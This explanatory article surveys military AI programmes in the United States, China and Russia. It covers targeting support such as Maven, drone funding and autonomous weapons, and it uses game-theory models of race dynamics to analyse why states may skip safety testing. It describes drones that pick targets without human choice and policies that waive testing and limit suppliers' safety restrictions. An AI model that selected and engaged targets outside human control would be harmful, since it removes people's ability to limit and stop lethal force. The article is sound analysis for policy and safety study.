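# Military AI Competition Between the United States, China and Russia, and the Lack of Binding Standards

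## What is military AI, and what are the three countries building?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, intelligence, command, logistics or cyber operations. The term covers both a program that forecasts demand for spare parts and a drone that selects and destroys a vehicle with nobody watching. The United States, China and Russia are all bringing military AI systems into service. The law of armed conflict applies to these systems, but the three countries share no treaty or technical standard specific to military AI.

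Most of the dispute over rules for military AI is about which parts of an attack a machine carries out and which parts a person does. A single drone can illustrate the possible ways to divide them.

### One drone, three ways to use it

A small attack drone might carry a camera, an explosive charge and a radio link to an operator several kilometres away. In the simplest arrangement, the drone may hold its altitude automatically, but the operator steers it by hand, searches the video for targets and decides what to hit.

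A computer-vision model, which is software that has learned from labelled images to recognise objects, can help the operator search the video. It works frame by frame, drawing a box around anything that resembles a tank and scoring how close the resemblance is. The operator approves or rejects each box. Software used this way is a decision-support system, meaning that it recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. How much judgement that person exercises depends on their time, information and workload. An operator with two minutes, a clear picture and a map of friendly units can exercise real judgement, while one with three seconds and forty boxes on the screen may exercise very little.

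In the last arrangement, the operator sends the drone to an area, gives it a class of target and perhaps a time limit, and does nothing further. The drone searches, finds a match and attacks. This makes it an autonomous weapon, meaning a system that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Diplomats call this a "lethal autonomous weapons system", or LAWS, and still argue over the wording. The Pentagon applies a similar test in Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons, which it last revised in 2023.

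Real drones often fall between these cases. Suppose an operator picks out a truck, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone flies the last few hundred metres alone while its software tracks the truck. A person chose the target, so the Pentagon's directive would class the drone as semi-autonomous. But if the truck passes behind trees and the software locks on to a different truck, no person chose the new target.

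The airframe, the camera and even the vision model can be identical in all of these cases, and the only difference may be a software setting. It is therefore hard to tell from a photograph whether a drone is an autonomous weapon. Autonomy also does not require modern AI. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships since about 1980, can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles by itself, using radar and fairly simple rules. Recent AI can also recognise particular objects in a cluttered scene, which lets designers attempt the same thing on land, among civilians and against targets that are harder to identify than a missile flying at a ship. Human control usually means a person's ability to understand, limit and stop what such a system does, and governments disagree about how much of it a weapon needs.

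### Four uses

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems are two of the four uses of military AI worth distinguishing. A third is command and control, the systems and procedures commanders use to see what is happening, match units to tasks and pass orders. A targeting tool might suggest a bridge as a target, while a command-and-control system also works out which aircraft is close enough, whether it carries the right bomb and who has to approve the strike. In nuclear forces, command and control includes the early-warning sensors, the links between a national leader and the launch crews, and the procedures that prove an order is genuine. AI could be used to sort sensor data at the warning stage long before anyone proposed letting software launch a missile.

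The newest military use of AI is running general-purpose large language models, the kind behind commercial chatbots, on the armed forces' own networks. Staff use them for anything from summarising regulations to drafting plans. Agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, do some of this work. Companies train these models for a broad civilian market, not for one military task, so there is no short list of things to test them on.

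The categories overlap in practice. Maven, the main American system, recommends targets, serves as a command-and-control display and has included a commercial language model.

The amount and quality of evidence available to outsiders differ greatly between the three countries. Official documents are good evidence of a government's intentions and funding requests, but weaker evidence that a system works. Contract notices, wreckage and press investigations come from outside the government concerned, but they give only a partial picture. A rival's intelligence service may know much that others don't, but it also has reasons to exaggerate the threat. The accounts below distinguish between these types of evidence where the difference affects how credible a claim is.

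### The United States

The American programme is the best documented of the three, mostly by the officials who run it. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department the administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy memorandum that directs the armed forces to become an "AI-first" warfighting force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which speed wins, and he rates moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He asks for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. He also lists seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users due within six months.

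In May, Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, reported to Congress on the January assignments. The table lists those assignments alongside his account in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026).

| Project | Assignment in January 2026 | Stanley's account in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms try out and scale new ways of fighting with, and against, AI | A semi-autonomous drone-swarm programme, in testing |
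| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) | US Indo-Pacific Command co-leads it |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-based simulation | A simulator for human-machine teams and new tactics, fed with data from live exercises |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Work on the legal and technical barriers between military and intelligence data |
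| Project Grant | Moving deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" | Work on the same barriers; Indo-Pacific Command co-leads it |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial AI models for three million personnel, at all classification levels | Over 1.2 million users |
| Enterprise Agents | A playbook for building and deploying agents in office work | No separate figure; GenAI.mil's "Agent Factory" has deployed over 60,000 agents |

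Stanley gives figures only for the office software, and they cover users and agents, not results. For the warfighting projects, Stanley describes only activity. It is also hard to say how one would recognize "dynamic pressure."

US forces have used Maven Smart System in a war. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, an attempt to relieve analysts who, by Stanley's account, spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. The data company Palantir built the present platform. It combines satellite and drone imagery, radar, other sensor data and intelligence reports, and flags possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax published as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. By that description,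 Maven is a decision-support and command-and-control system, not an autonomous weapon.

Maven was tested on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in early 2026. Stanley told Congress that, within weeks, Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets". He did not say how many of those targets the software proposed and how many analysts found and merely recorded in it. He claimed in one passage that targeting timelines fell from days to seconds, and in another that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. These may be two different measurements, but he defined neither, and both come from the office that runs the system. None of these figures measures how well the targeting worked or whom its errors harmed.

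The Pentagon's commitment to Maven is easier to establish. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, a status that brings its own stable funding, by the end of September. The ceiling on Palantir's contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion by May 2025. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reports that the department asked for more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to widen access. The same article qualifies the testimony. Its sources cautioned that the department had disclosed little evidence that the system had moved beyond fragmented deployments, and an official did not say whether every combatant command (a top-level headquarters that runs operations for a region or function) could use the latest version. The Pentagon's AI chief was more upbeat in September, when he credited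 Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

Some of Maven's functions have depended on Claude, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. Reuters described this as a complication because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the company's safety restrictions. The department is also planning its own computing capacity. Stanley outlined national centres of 100 megawatts or more for training large models on classified data, regional centres of 10 megawatts or more, and portable units of up to one megawatt that would keep working if a front-line force lost its connections.

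Drones account for the largest sums, though most of the money has only been requested. The Biden administration's Replicator initiative aimed to buy thousands of "attritable" drones, cheap enough to lose, mainly for the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, has since absorbed it. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration asked for up to $54.6 billion for 2027, an increase of more than 24,000 percent according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Officials also presented a figure of $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", which appears to be much the same money under another heading, and a further $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone weapons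 and aircraft such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a semi-autonomous drone that will fly alongside crewed fighters.

Congress has not provided that money. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration put the $53.6 billion, along with $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, into a reconciliation package, a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". The package had not advanced when the Senate's spending bill came out, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense*, and temporary government funding runs out on 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summary of that bill lists a proposed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion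 for DAWG, far less than the $54.6 billion.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the most ambitious piece of reorganisation, an Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) under a four-star officer. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning some control over people, money and purchasing, as the Army and Navy have. According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), his reason is that the acquisition system cannot keep up with change on the battlefield. The announcement is well attested, but the command does not yet exist. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* gives a target date of 1 October 2027 and notes that a Senate committee has approved a version of the plan but the House has not yet agreed.

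An interim effort, Project Agincourt, is meant to prepare for the command by bringing operators, engineers and companies into short development cycles and by testing systems in exercises and, where possible, in combat. Elon Musk, the drone-maker Palmer Luckey and the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich are leading a parallel study of future warfare, with a report due in January 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Start-up money for the command depends on the stalled reconciliation bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). A Pentagon memo published on 3 December sets further milestones, including choosing a nominee to lead the command by early January, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress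 for the plan as uncertain.

### China

In Chinese doctrine, warfare develops in stages. Mechanised forces gave way to "informationized" ones, which fight through networks and shared data, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects "intelligentized" warfare to follow, with AI speeding up or taking over parts of sensing, deciding and striking. The 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in October 2022 that China should speed up the development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities. These official statements describe aims in fairly general terms.

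Most English-language accounts rely on the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on Chinese military power for operational detail. The reports describe a concept, which they translate as "multi-domain precision warfare", under which the PLA would use big data and AI to find weak points in how US forces operate and then direct strikes from several services at those points. This description is consistent with the direction of the white paper, but it is one military's interpretation of another, and it comes from a department that is asking for money to counter what it describes.

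Procurement records provide evidence that does not rely on either government's account of itself. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 66,000 PLA purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. The purchases included software for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in uncrewed vehicles. Much of this was mundane and similar to what the Pentagon was buying at the time. A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covered 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Large state-owned defence firms were prominent among the suppliers, along with universities and many younger companies outside the traditional defence sector. Neither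 study covers the PLA's secret contracts, which are not published and presumably include the most sensitive weapons.

Chinese military work also involves general-purpose models. In October 2025 Reuters reported on patents, research papers and tenders that referred to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also reported on a vehicle from the state arms-maker Norinco that uses DeepSeek's technology and that Norinco advertises as able to carry out combat-support tasks by itself. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents existed, and neither a tender nor a patent proves that a system was built.

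The most visible evidence came on 3 September 2025, when China held a military parade in Beijing for the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War. Trucks carried uncrewed aircraft past the stands, including the GJ-11 stealth attack drone, several designs for flying alongside crewed fighters, and larger tailless types that Chinese commentators presented as uncrewed fighters. Large uncrewed submarines also took part. The parade is decent evidence of the weapons' size and shape and of China's ambition, but it does not show how many of the aircraft are in service or whether their software can choose a target.

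The PLA has not fought a major war since its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. It has no combat record with military AI comparable to that of the United States in Iran or Russia in Ukraine, and its exercises are a poor substitute for combat against an enemy that uses jamming and deception.

### Russia

Russia has published less doctrine than the United States or China and has been using drones in a large war for longer than either. Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world is still the most famous official statement on the subject. Russia's 2019 national AI strategy deals mostly with the economy. Under the pressure of the war, the Defence Ministry set up an AI department in 2022 and formed the Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch in 2025.

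Drones in Ukraine carry targeting software mainly because of jamming. A drone that can hold a lock on its target does not need a radio link for the last stretch of its flight. Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on), has had some of this ability, though observers disagree about how well it works. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate said in an analysis published in June 2025 that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, uses AI to search for and select targets by itself, and runs the software on an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a Chinese-made minicomputer.

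That report's claim about the drone's hardware is strong, even though it comes from an enemy, because investigators can photograph a circuit board and trace its serial numbers. Its claim about the drone's behaviour is an inference. A capable processor and a vision model show that the drone could select targets unaided, but showing that it did so on a given day would require logs or a very clear series of observed attacks. Russia also uses drones that avoid jamming without AI, because they are controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable. A good part of its success with drones comes from these and from using drones in large numbers. Its more advanced aircraft have fared less well. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down Russia's own S-70 Okhotnik, a large stealth drone, over eastern Ukraine, apparently after operators lost control of the drone.

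The V2U's processor is one example of Russia's wider dependence on foreign chips. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), a report from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems and found at least 450 types of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. Sanctions have made such parts more expensive and slower to obtain, but they have not stopped the supply, because many of the chips are ordinary commercial goods that pass through several countries before reaching Russia.

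Perimeter, the nuclear retaliation system that Western writers call the "Dead Hand", dates from the Cold War. Soviet engineers built it so that a first strike on Moscow could not prevent a counterattack, and it went on duty in 1985. The best public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear communications, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on him. In a crisis the leadership would switch the system on, in effect giving advance permission to retaliate. The system then monitored whether links to the General Staff still worked, and whether seismic, light and radiation sensors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the links had failed and explosions had occurred, authority passed to a small crew of officers in a deep bunker, who could launch command rockets. These rockets would fly across the country and broadcast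 launch orders to the surviving missiles.

In this account, a person still took the last step. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but Yarynich maintained that they did not build it. The commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty, and Russian officials have since mentioned it as a warning. Its current condition is secret. The logic Yarynich described consists of fixed conditions and does not learn from data. Claims that Russia has since added AI go beyond the public evidence.

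### Why the spending totals do not compare

The available spending figures cannot show which country is ahead because they measure different things. The $54.6 billion for DAWG is a request that Congress has not granted, while CSET's estimate for China, more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems, is extrapolated from open contracts from 2020. The ratio between these two figures, about 34 to 1, is therefore not a meaningful comparison. Russia publishes no total for military AI.

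The spending categories also differ. The American drone request covers airframes, munitions and logistics as well as software, and no public breakdown separates spending on autonomy from spending on hardware. Beijing announces a single defence budget that leaves out some military spending. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that the true total was 40 to 90 percent higher, a wide range that reflects the uncertainty of the estimate. An engineer or an electric motor also costs much less in Shenzhen than in California, so a dollar converted at the market exchange rate buys more in China.

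Civilian spending is the largest distortion in comparisons of military AI budgets. Stanley told Congress that American private spending on AI infrastructure exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon can rent or license the results without any of that sum appearing in a defence budget. He also cited unnamed experts who put Chinese state investment in the energy and computing behind AI at $150 billion to $300 billion over recent decades. That estimate comes from a rival of China, its upper end is twice its lower end, and much of the energy and computing it counts serves ordinary commerce.

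### Who appears to lead, and in what

Nobody outside the three militaries can rank their targeting software, because the militaries do not publish error rates measured under comparable conditions. Counts of users or targets do not measure accuracy. Outsiders can compare the three countries' experience, industry and access to components, but the ranking is different for each.

The United States appears to lead in decision support and in general-purpose models. It has run a large air campaign through one AI-enabled system and given more than a million staff access to commercial models, and its companies build many of the strongest models. Hegseth claims this lead outright in his memorandum, and outside evidence mostly supports the claim. Pentagon officials admit that the United States does not have the same lead in producing cheap weapons in large numbers. Stanley complained about firing multi-million-dollar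 missiles at $20,000 drones and said the model to copy was Ukraine, which produces millions of drones a year with its suppliers.

China's advantage is manufacturing. Its firms dominate the world market for small commercial drones and their motors, batteries and cameras, so both sides in the Ukraine war depend on Chinese parts. China could probably outbuild either rival in a long war. But it lacks combat experience and has difficulty getting the best AI chips because of American export controls. Tenders that Reuters examined in 2025 showed PLA-linked buyers still looking for Nvidia processors.

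Russia has more experience than the United States or China in using military AI against a capable opponent. Its units have spent years adapting drones and tactics to Ukrainian countermeasures, sometimes within weeks, and Hegseth wants his new command to adapt in the same way. Russia lags in almost all the resources needed for military AI, including chips, large models and the money for both. It copes by using foreign parts. According to Ukrainian intelligence, its V2U attack drone finds its own targets using an American processor on a Chinese board.

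## Why would competition make a state accept more risk?

A government that deploys a military AI system before testing it fully takes a risk that it could reduce by waiting. But waiting puts it at a disadvantage if a rival does not wait. The resulting pressure, in which each rival moves faster because the others may, is usually called race dynamics.

This problem is older than AI. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, even when neither side wants a war. If one country buys drones to hold off an invasion and its neighbour sees that they could also support one, the neighbour buys its own, and the first country now faces a threat it helped create. Jervis argued that states can escape this more easily when defending is easier than attacking and when defensive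 equipment looks different from offensive equipment.

A state usually can't tell whether a rival's military AI is meant for defence or attack. A targeting platform that finds an invading column will also find the other side's air defences on the first night of an attack. The state also can't see the software setting that decides whether a rival's drone waits for an operator's approval.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applies the security dilemma to the speed of combat in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Machines can react faster than people even where their decisions are worse. If one side lets software decide when to fire, the other may feel it has to follow, although both would rather keep people in charge. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if a competitor's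 machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Scharre compares this with high-frequency trading, where automated trades made in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators make stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator has the power to make two armies stop fighting.

Governments can also trade safety for speed long before any fighting, by cutting short the tests.

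### A worked example

Suppose two states, A and B, are each about to field a new military AI system and can either test it fully first or field it early. The numbers here are invented. Full testing leaves a 1 percent chance of a serious accident, such as a system firing across a border and starting a war neither government wanted. Early fielding leaves a 10 percent chance. If either state has an accident, both lose 100 points. If only one state fields early, it gains a lead worth 20 points and the other loses 20.

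| | B tests fully | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −31, B: 9 |
| **A fields early** | A: 9, B: −31 | A: −20, B: −20 |

When both states test, each creates a 1 percent risk, and each state loses 2 on average. When both field early, each creates a 10 percent risk, so each state loses 20 on average and neither has a lead. If only A fields early, the risks add up to 11 percent, and each state loses 11 on average before A's lead is counted. With the lead included, A gains 9 and B loses 31.

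If B tests, A gets 9 by fielding early and −2 by testing. If B fields early, A gets −20 by doing the same and −31 by testing. Fielding early is better by 11 in both cases because it is worth 20 in competitive terms and adds 9 in expected accident losses (a nine-percentage-point higher chance of losing 100). It remains A's better choice, whatever B does, as long as the lead is worth more than 9. B reasons the same way, so both field early and get −20, when both could have had −2 by testing.

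This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even when both states are rational and well informed. Each state considers the loss of 9 that its own haste causes it but ignores the loss of 9 that the same haste causes its rival. A promise to test doesn't solve the problem, because each state would do better by breaking the promise unless the other could notice and respond.

### Capability, safety and enmity

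Real rivals differ in ability and can choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled both features in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model was meant for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, not armies buying drones, but they offer it for any technology race where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety effort *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when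 *e* is 1.

Cutting safety a little makes a team more likely to win but also makes its victory more dangerous. Armstrong et al.'s "Racing to the Precipice" calculates the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With *n* teams, each team's safety level at equilibrium is then *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Safety falls as enmity (*e*) or the number of teams rises. It increases with μ, the importance of skill, because when skill decides most races, skimping on precautions gains a team little.

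Putting numbers into their formulas shows how much the other conditions matter. These are the chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowing where it stands can make a team more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, while one that doesn't know its position can't tell whether a gamble would help. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, since the leader's safety effort can be no greater than its margin over the runner-up divided by *e*. With *e* at 1 and a margin of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

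Extra competitors usually add to the danger because they tend to narrow the gap between the leading teams, and because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness. But extra competitors can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With μ at 10 and *e* at 1, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

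None of these percentages is an estimate for the United States, China and Russia. Nobody has measured their enmity on a scale from 0 to 1, and I know of no way to do it that all three would accept. The model can show which conditions reduce safety, if its assumptions hold for weapons.

### Where the assumptions are weak

The most doubtful assumption is that a rushed weapon brings a lead. In the worked example, suppose that early fielding gives an advantage only some of the time, because the system often fails in the field. If that chance is below 45 percent, the expected lead is worth less than 9 and both states do better to test. Scharre notes that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment, and often accept extra weight or lower performance to get it. This is probably the best reason to doubt that rivalry always lowers standards. But the risk of failure can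 restrain a government only if it knows the system is unreliable, and it would learn that through testing.

An accident may also harm mainly the state that causes it, as when a drone crashes on its own troops. In the example, both states would still rush. If the owner loses 100 in an accident and the rival loses nothing, fielding early adds 9 to the owner's expected loss but brings a lead worth 20. When both rush, each now loses 10 instead of 20. The added loss would nearly cancel the lead only if the owner bore the whole 200, which would raise the added loss to 18.

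The American V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, is an example of an owner taking such a risk. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 US service members in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Armed forces can therefore skip tests without pressure from a foreign rival, so skipped tests alone are weak evidence of competition between states.

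*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period they can wait, deploy a modest version that they understand well, or deploy the most powerful version they can build. If the state that is behind is weak or only moderately hostile, it holds back until it catches up, and in that case a close race is more dangerous. If it is highly hostile and nearly as capable as the leader, it gambles on technology that it doesn't yet understand, and the danger falls once it catches up. Greater hostility never lowers the risk in this model. The main results also held in a version where accidents hurt mainly the state that deployed the technology, even though states no longer had the motive of winning before a reckless rival caused a disaster.

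Their least intuitive result is that safer technology can lead to more accidents. In the worked example, suppose early fielding carries a 25 percent accident risk instead of 10. A state would now lose 24 from the extra risk, more than it would gain from the lead, so both states test and lose only 2 each. Engineers then reduce the risk of early fielding to 15 percent. The loss from the extra risk falls to 14, which is less than the gain from the lead, so both states field early and lose 30 each. Economists call this risk compensation. Any safety improvement still helps where states are already fielding the dangerous version, so this isn't an argument against safety research in general.

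A related model, *The IAEA Solution*, describes one way out of the competition, in which the leader shares other technical knowledge and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology.

### Misjudging the rival

Governments rarely know how far ahead or behind they are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revises the 2013 model to account for this. The highest score no longer always wins, because luck also affects the outcome. How much it does depends on what the paper calls decisiveness. With no decisiveness the outcome is a coin toss, and with perfect decisiveness even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

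A state that learns about its rival's capabilities may find that the two are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case they cut safety to get ahead. Cutting safety for a small lead helps only if small leads tend to win. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge above a decisiveness of 6, a level at which a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. Below that level, public knowledge was safer. The 2013 warning about too much information therefore applies mainly to very decisive races.

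A model in which the loser can also cause accidents suits weapons better than one with a single winner, because the United States, China and Russia will all field systems regardless of who is ahead. Safety effort fell further in this model because each state received less of the benefit of its own care.

The main historical case is the "missile gap". In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A bluff can therefore speed up the rival it was meant to discourage. But the mistake may not have caused the whole build-up, since the American force kept growing after the correction and passed 1,000 missiles by 1965.

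Military AI looks more like a race of low decisiveness. It has many uses, each of the three countries seems to lead in something different, and an enemy can often counter a new drone within weeks. If that is right, the three would probably be safer knowing more about each other's systems. Their leaders may not see it that way. Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world describes an extremely decisive race, and a government that believes this claim has a reason to accept more risk even if the claim is wrong.

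A state's beliefs about what its rival will do can matter as much as its beliefs about what the rival can do. They made no difference in the original example, where early fielding was always the better choice. They do matter if a lead is worth only 5 to the state that has it, while the other state still loses 20. This describes governments that fear falling behind more than they want to get ahead, which is close to what Jervis had in mind. If B tests, A now gets −6 by fielding early and −2 by testing, so it tests. If B fields early, A gets −20 by fielding early and −31 by testing, so it fields early. Once both states are testing, or both are fielding early, neither gains by changing course alone. Fielding early is A's better choice only if it puts the chance of B doing so above about 27 percent. Two cautious governments can therefore both field early through suspicion alone.

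### The dispute over "arms race"

In 2015, AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that military work on autonomous weapons would set off a "global AI arms race". Supporters of military AI also adopted the phrase. According to Quaranto, a writer on peacebuilding, many in the American national-security elite believe that such a race is under way and that the United States must win it.

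Paul Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for AI competition and prefers "security dilemma". He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, rather than a weapon, and that most of its uses have nothing to do with war. He also applies a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, in which an arms race means that two or more rivals of comparable strength raise their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth is about 4 to 5 percent a year, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, he said the share was still roughly 1 percent and described the rivalry as a competition over who adopts the technology best.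 The term "arms race" is still in use, including in the title of Defense One's 2025 interview with him, *Paul Scharre explains the global AI arms race*.

One answer is that Wallace's definition omits qualitative arms races, in which states compete to develop better technology. Scholars have long distinguished these from quantitative races, in which states accumulate more of the same weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat AI as a qualitative race. They aren't replying to Scharre, but the distinction weakens his argument about budgets, because a state can cut corners on a cheap program as easily as on an expensive one.

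The budgets have also changed. The $54.6 billion drone request for fiscal 2027, which Congress has not granted, equals about 5 percent of the $1.1 trillion that a Senate subcommittee has proposed for defence. This doesn't show that the label fits, because Wallace's test concerns the growth of total military spending on both sides, and the figures for China and Russia are too poor to show whether their AI spending is rising in response to America's.

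Scharre concedes that militaries could fall into an "arms race in speed", a term he borrows from biologists, who use it for predators and prey that keep evolving faster without either gaining on the other. He told TIME that a lack of coordination could still lead to a dangerous arms race. He also expects that armed forces may field unsafe systems to get ahead of competitors, which is what people who warn of an arms race usually fear.

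He objects to the phrase partly because of its effect on people who hear it. In a Foreign Affairs (2019) article, he argued that the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, is the real danger for each country, because it prompts everyone to rush out unsafe systems. Pascal and Hwang (2019) likewise warned in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* that an arms-race approach would serve American interests worse than a mix of competition and cooperation. In his memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth took the opposite view and told the armed forces that speed wins.

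Whether talk of a race does harm depends on what governments want. If they mainly fear falling behind, such talk can raise their suspicion that a rival will skip testing past the point at which rushing becomes the sensible choice (27 percent in the example above). If each would rush to gain the lead even against a rival it trusted to test, changing the language will not stop them, and they would need an agreement that makes rushing less worthwhile.

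## Have the three governments accepted more risk?

The US government says it has accepted more risk. In the Department of War's 9 January strategy, Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Russia has shown a similar willingness to accept risk in combat. China is the hardest to judge because its officers write openly about the dangers of military AI while its leadership demands faster progress.

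Hegseth's detailed orders are clearer than the slogan, because he does not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. But elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" for policies that agree with each other, so he may only have meant that nobody should wait for every office to sign off.

### What the January strategy changed

Before the campaign against Iran began, Hegseth listed testing and certification as "blockers", along with contracting and hiring, and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Many of the Pentagon's safeguards for AI, including Directive 3000.09, are internal policy, so the board can waive them. It cannot waive the federal law that requires realistic tests before most major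 weapons go into full production. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers.

Software normally needs an "authorization to operate", in which an official formally accepts the security risk of running it on a military network. Hegseth wants offices to accept each other's authorizations quickly. This avoids duplicate work and adds little risk when the networks are similar, but the risk grows if a unit uses the software for something the original unit never tried.

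The memo also changes officials' incentives. The Pentagon's AI office must measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those figures. Hegseth sets no such measure for error rates or accidents. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. The 30-day deadline for new commercial models becomes a "primary procurement criterion", which favours suppliers that can deliver quickly over those that want more time for checks.

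Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that language, suppliers could no longer forbid uses that the law allows.

He applied similar reasoning to counter-drone weapons in September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials can grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, so the burden of justification falls on the person who refuses. The memo does not change the rules on operational use. Waiting is also a real danger for a base that expects a drone attack.

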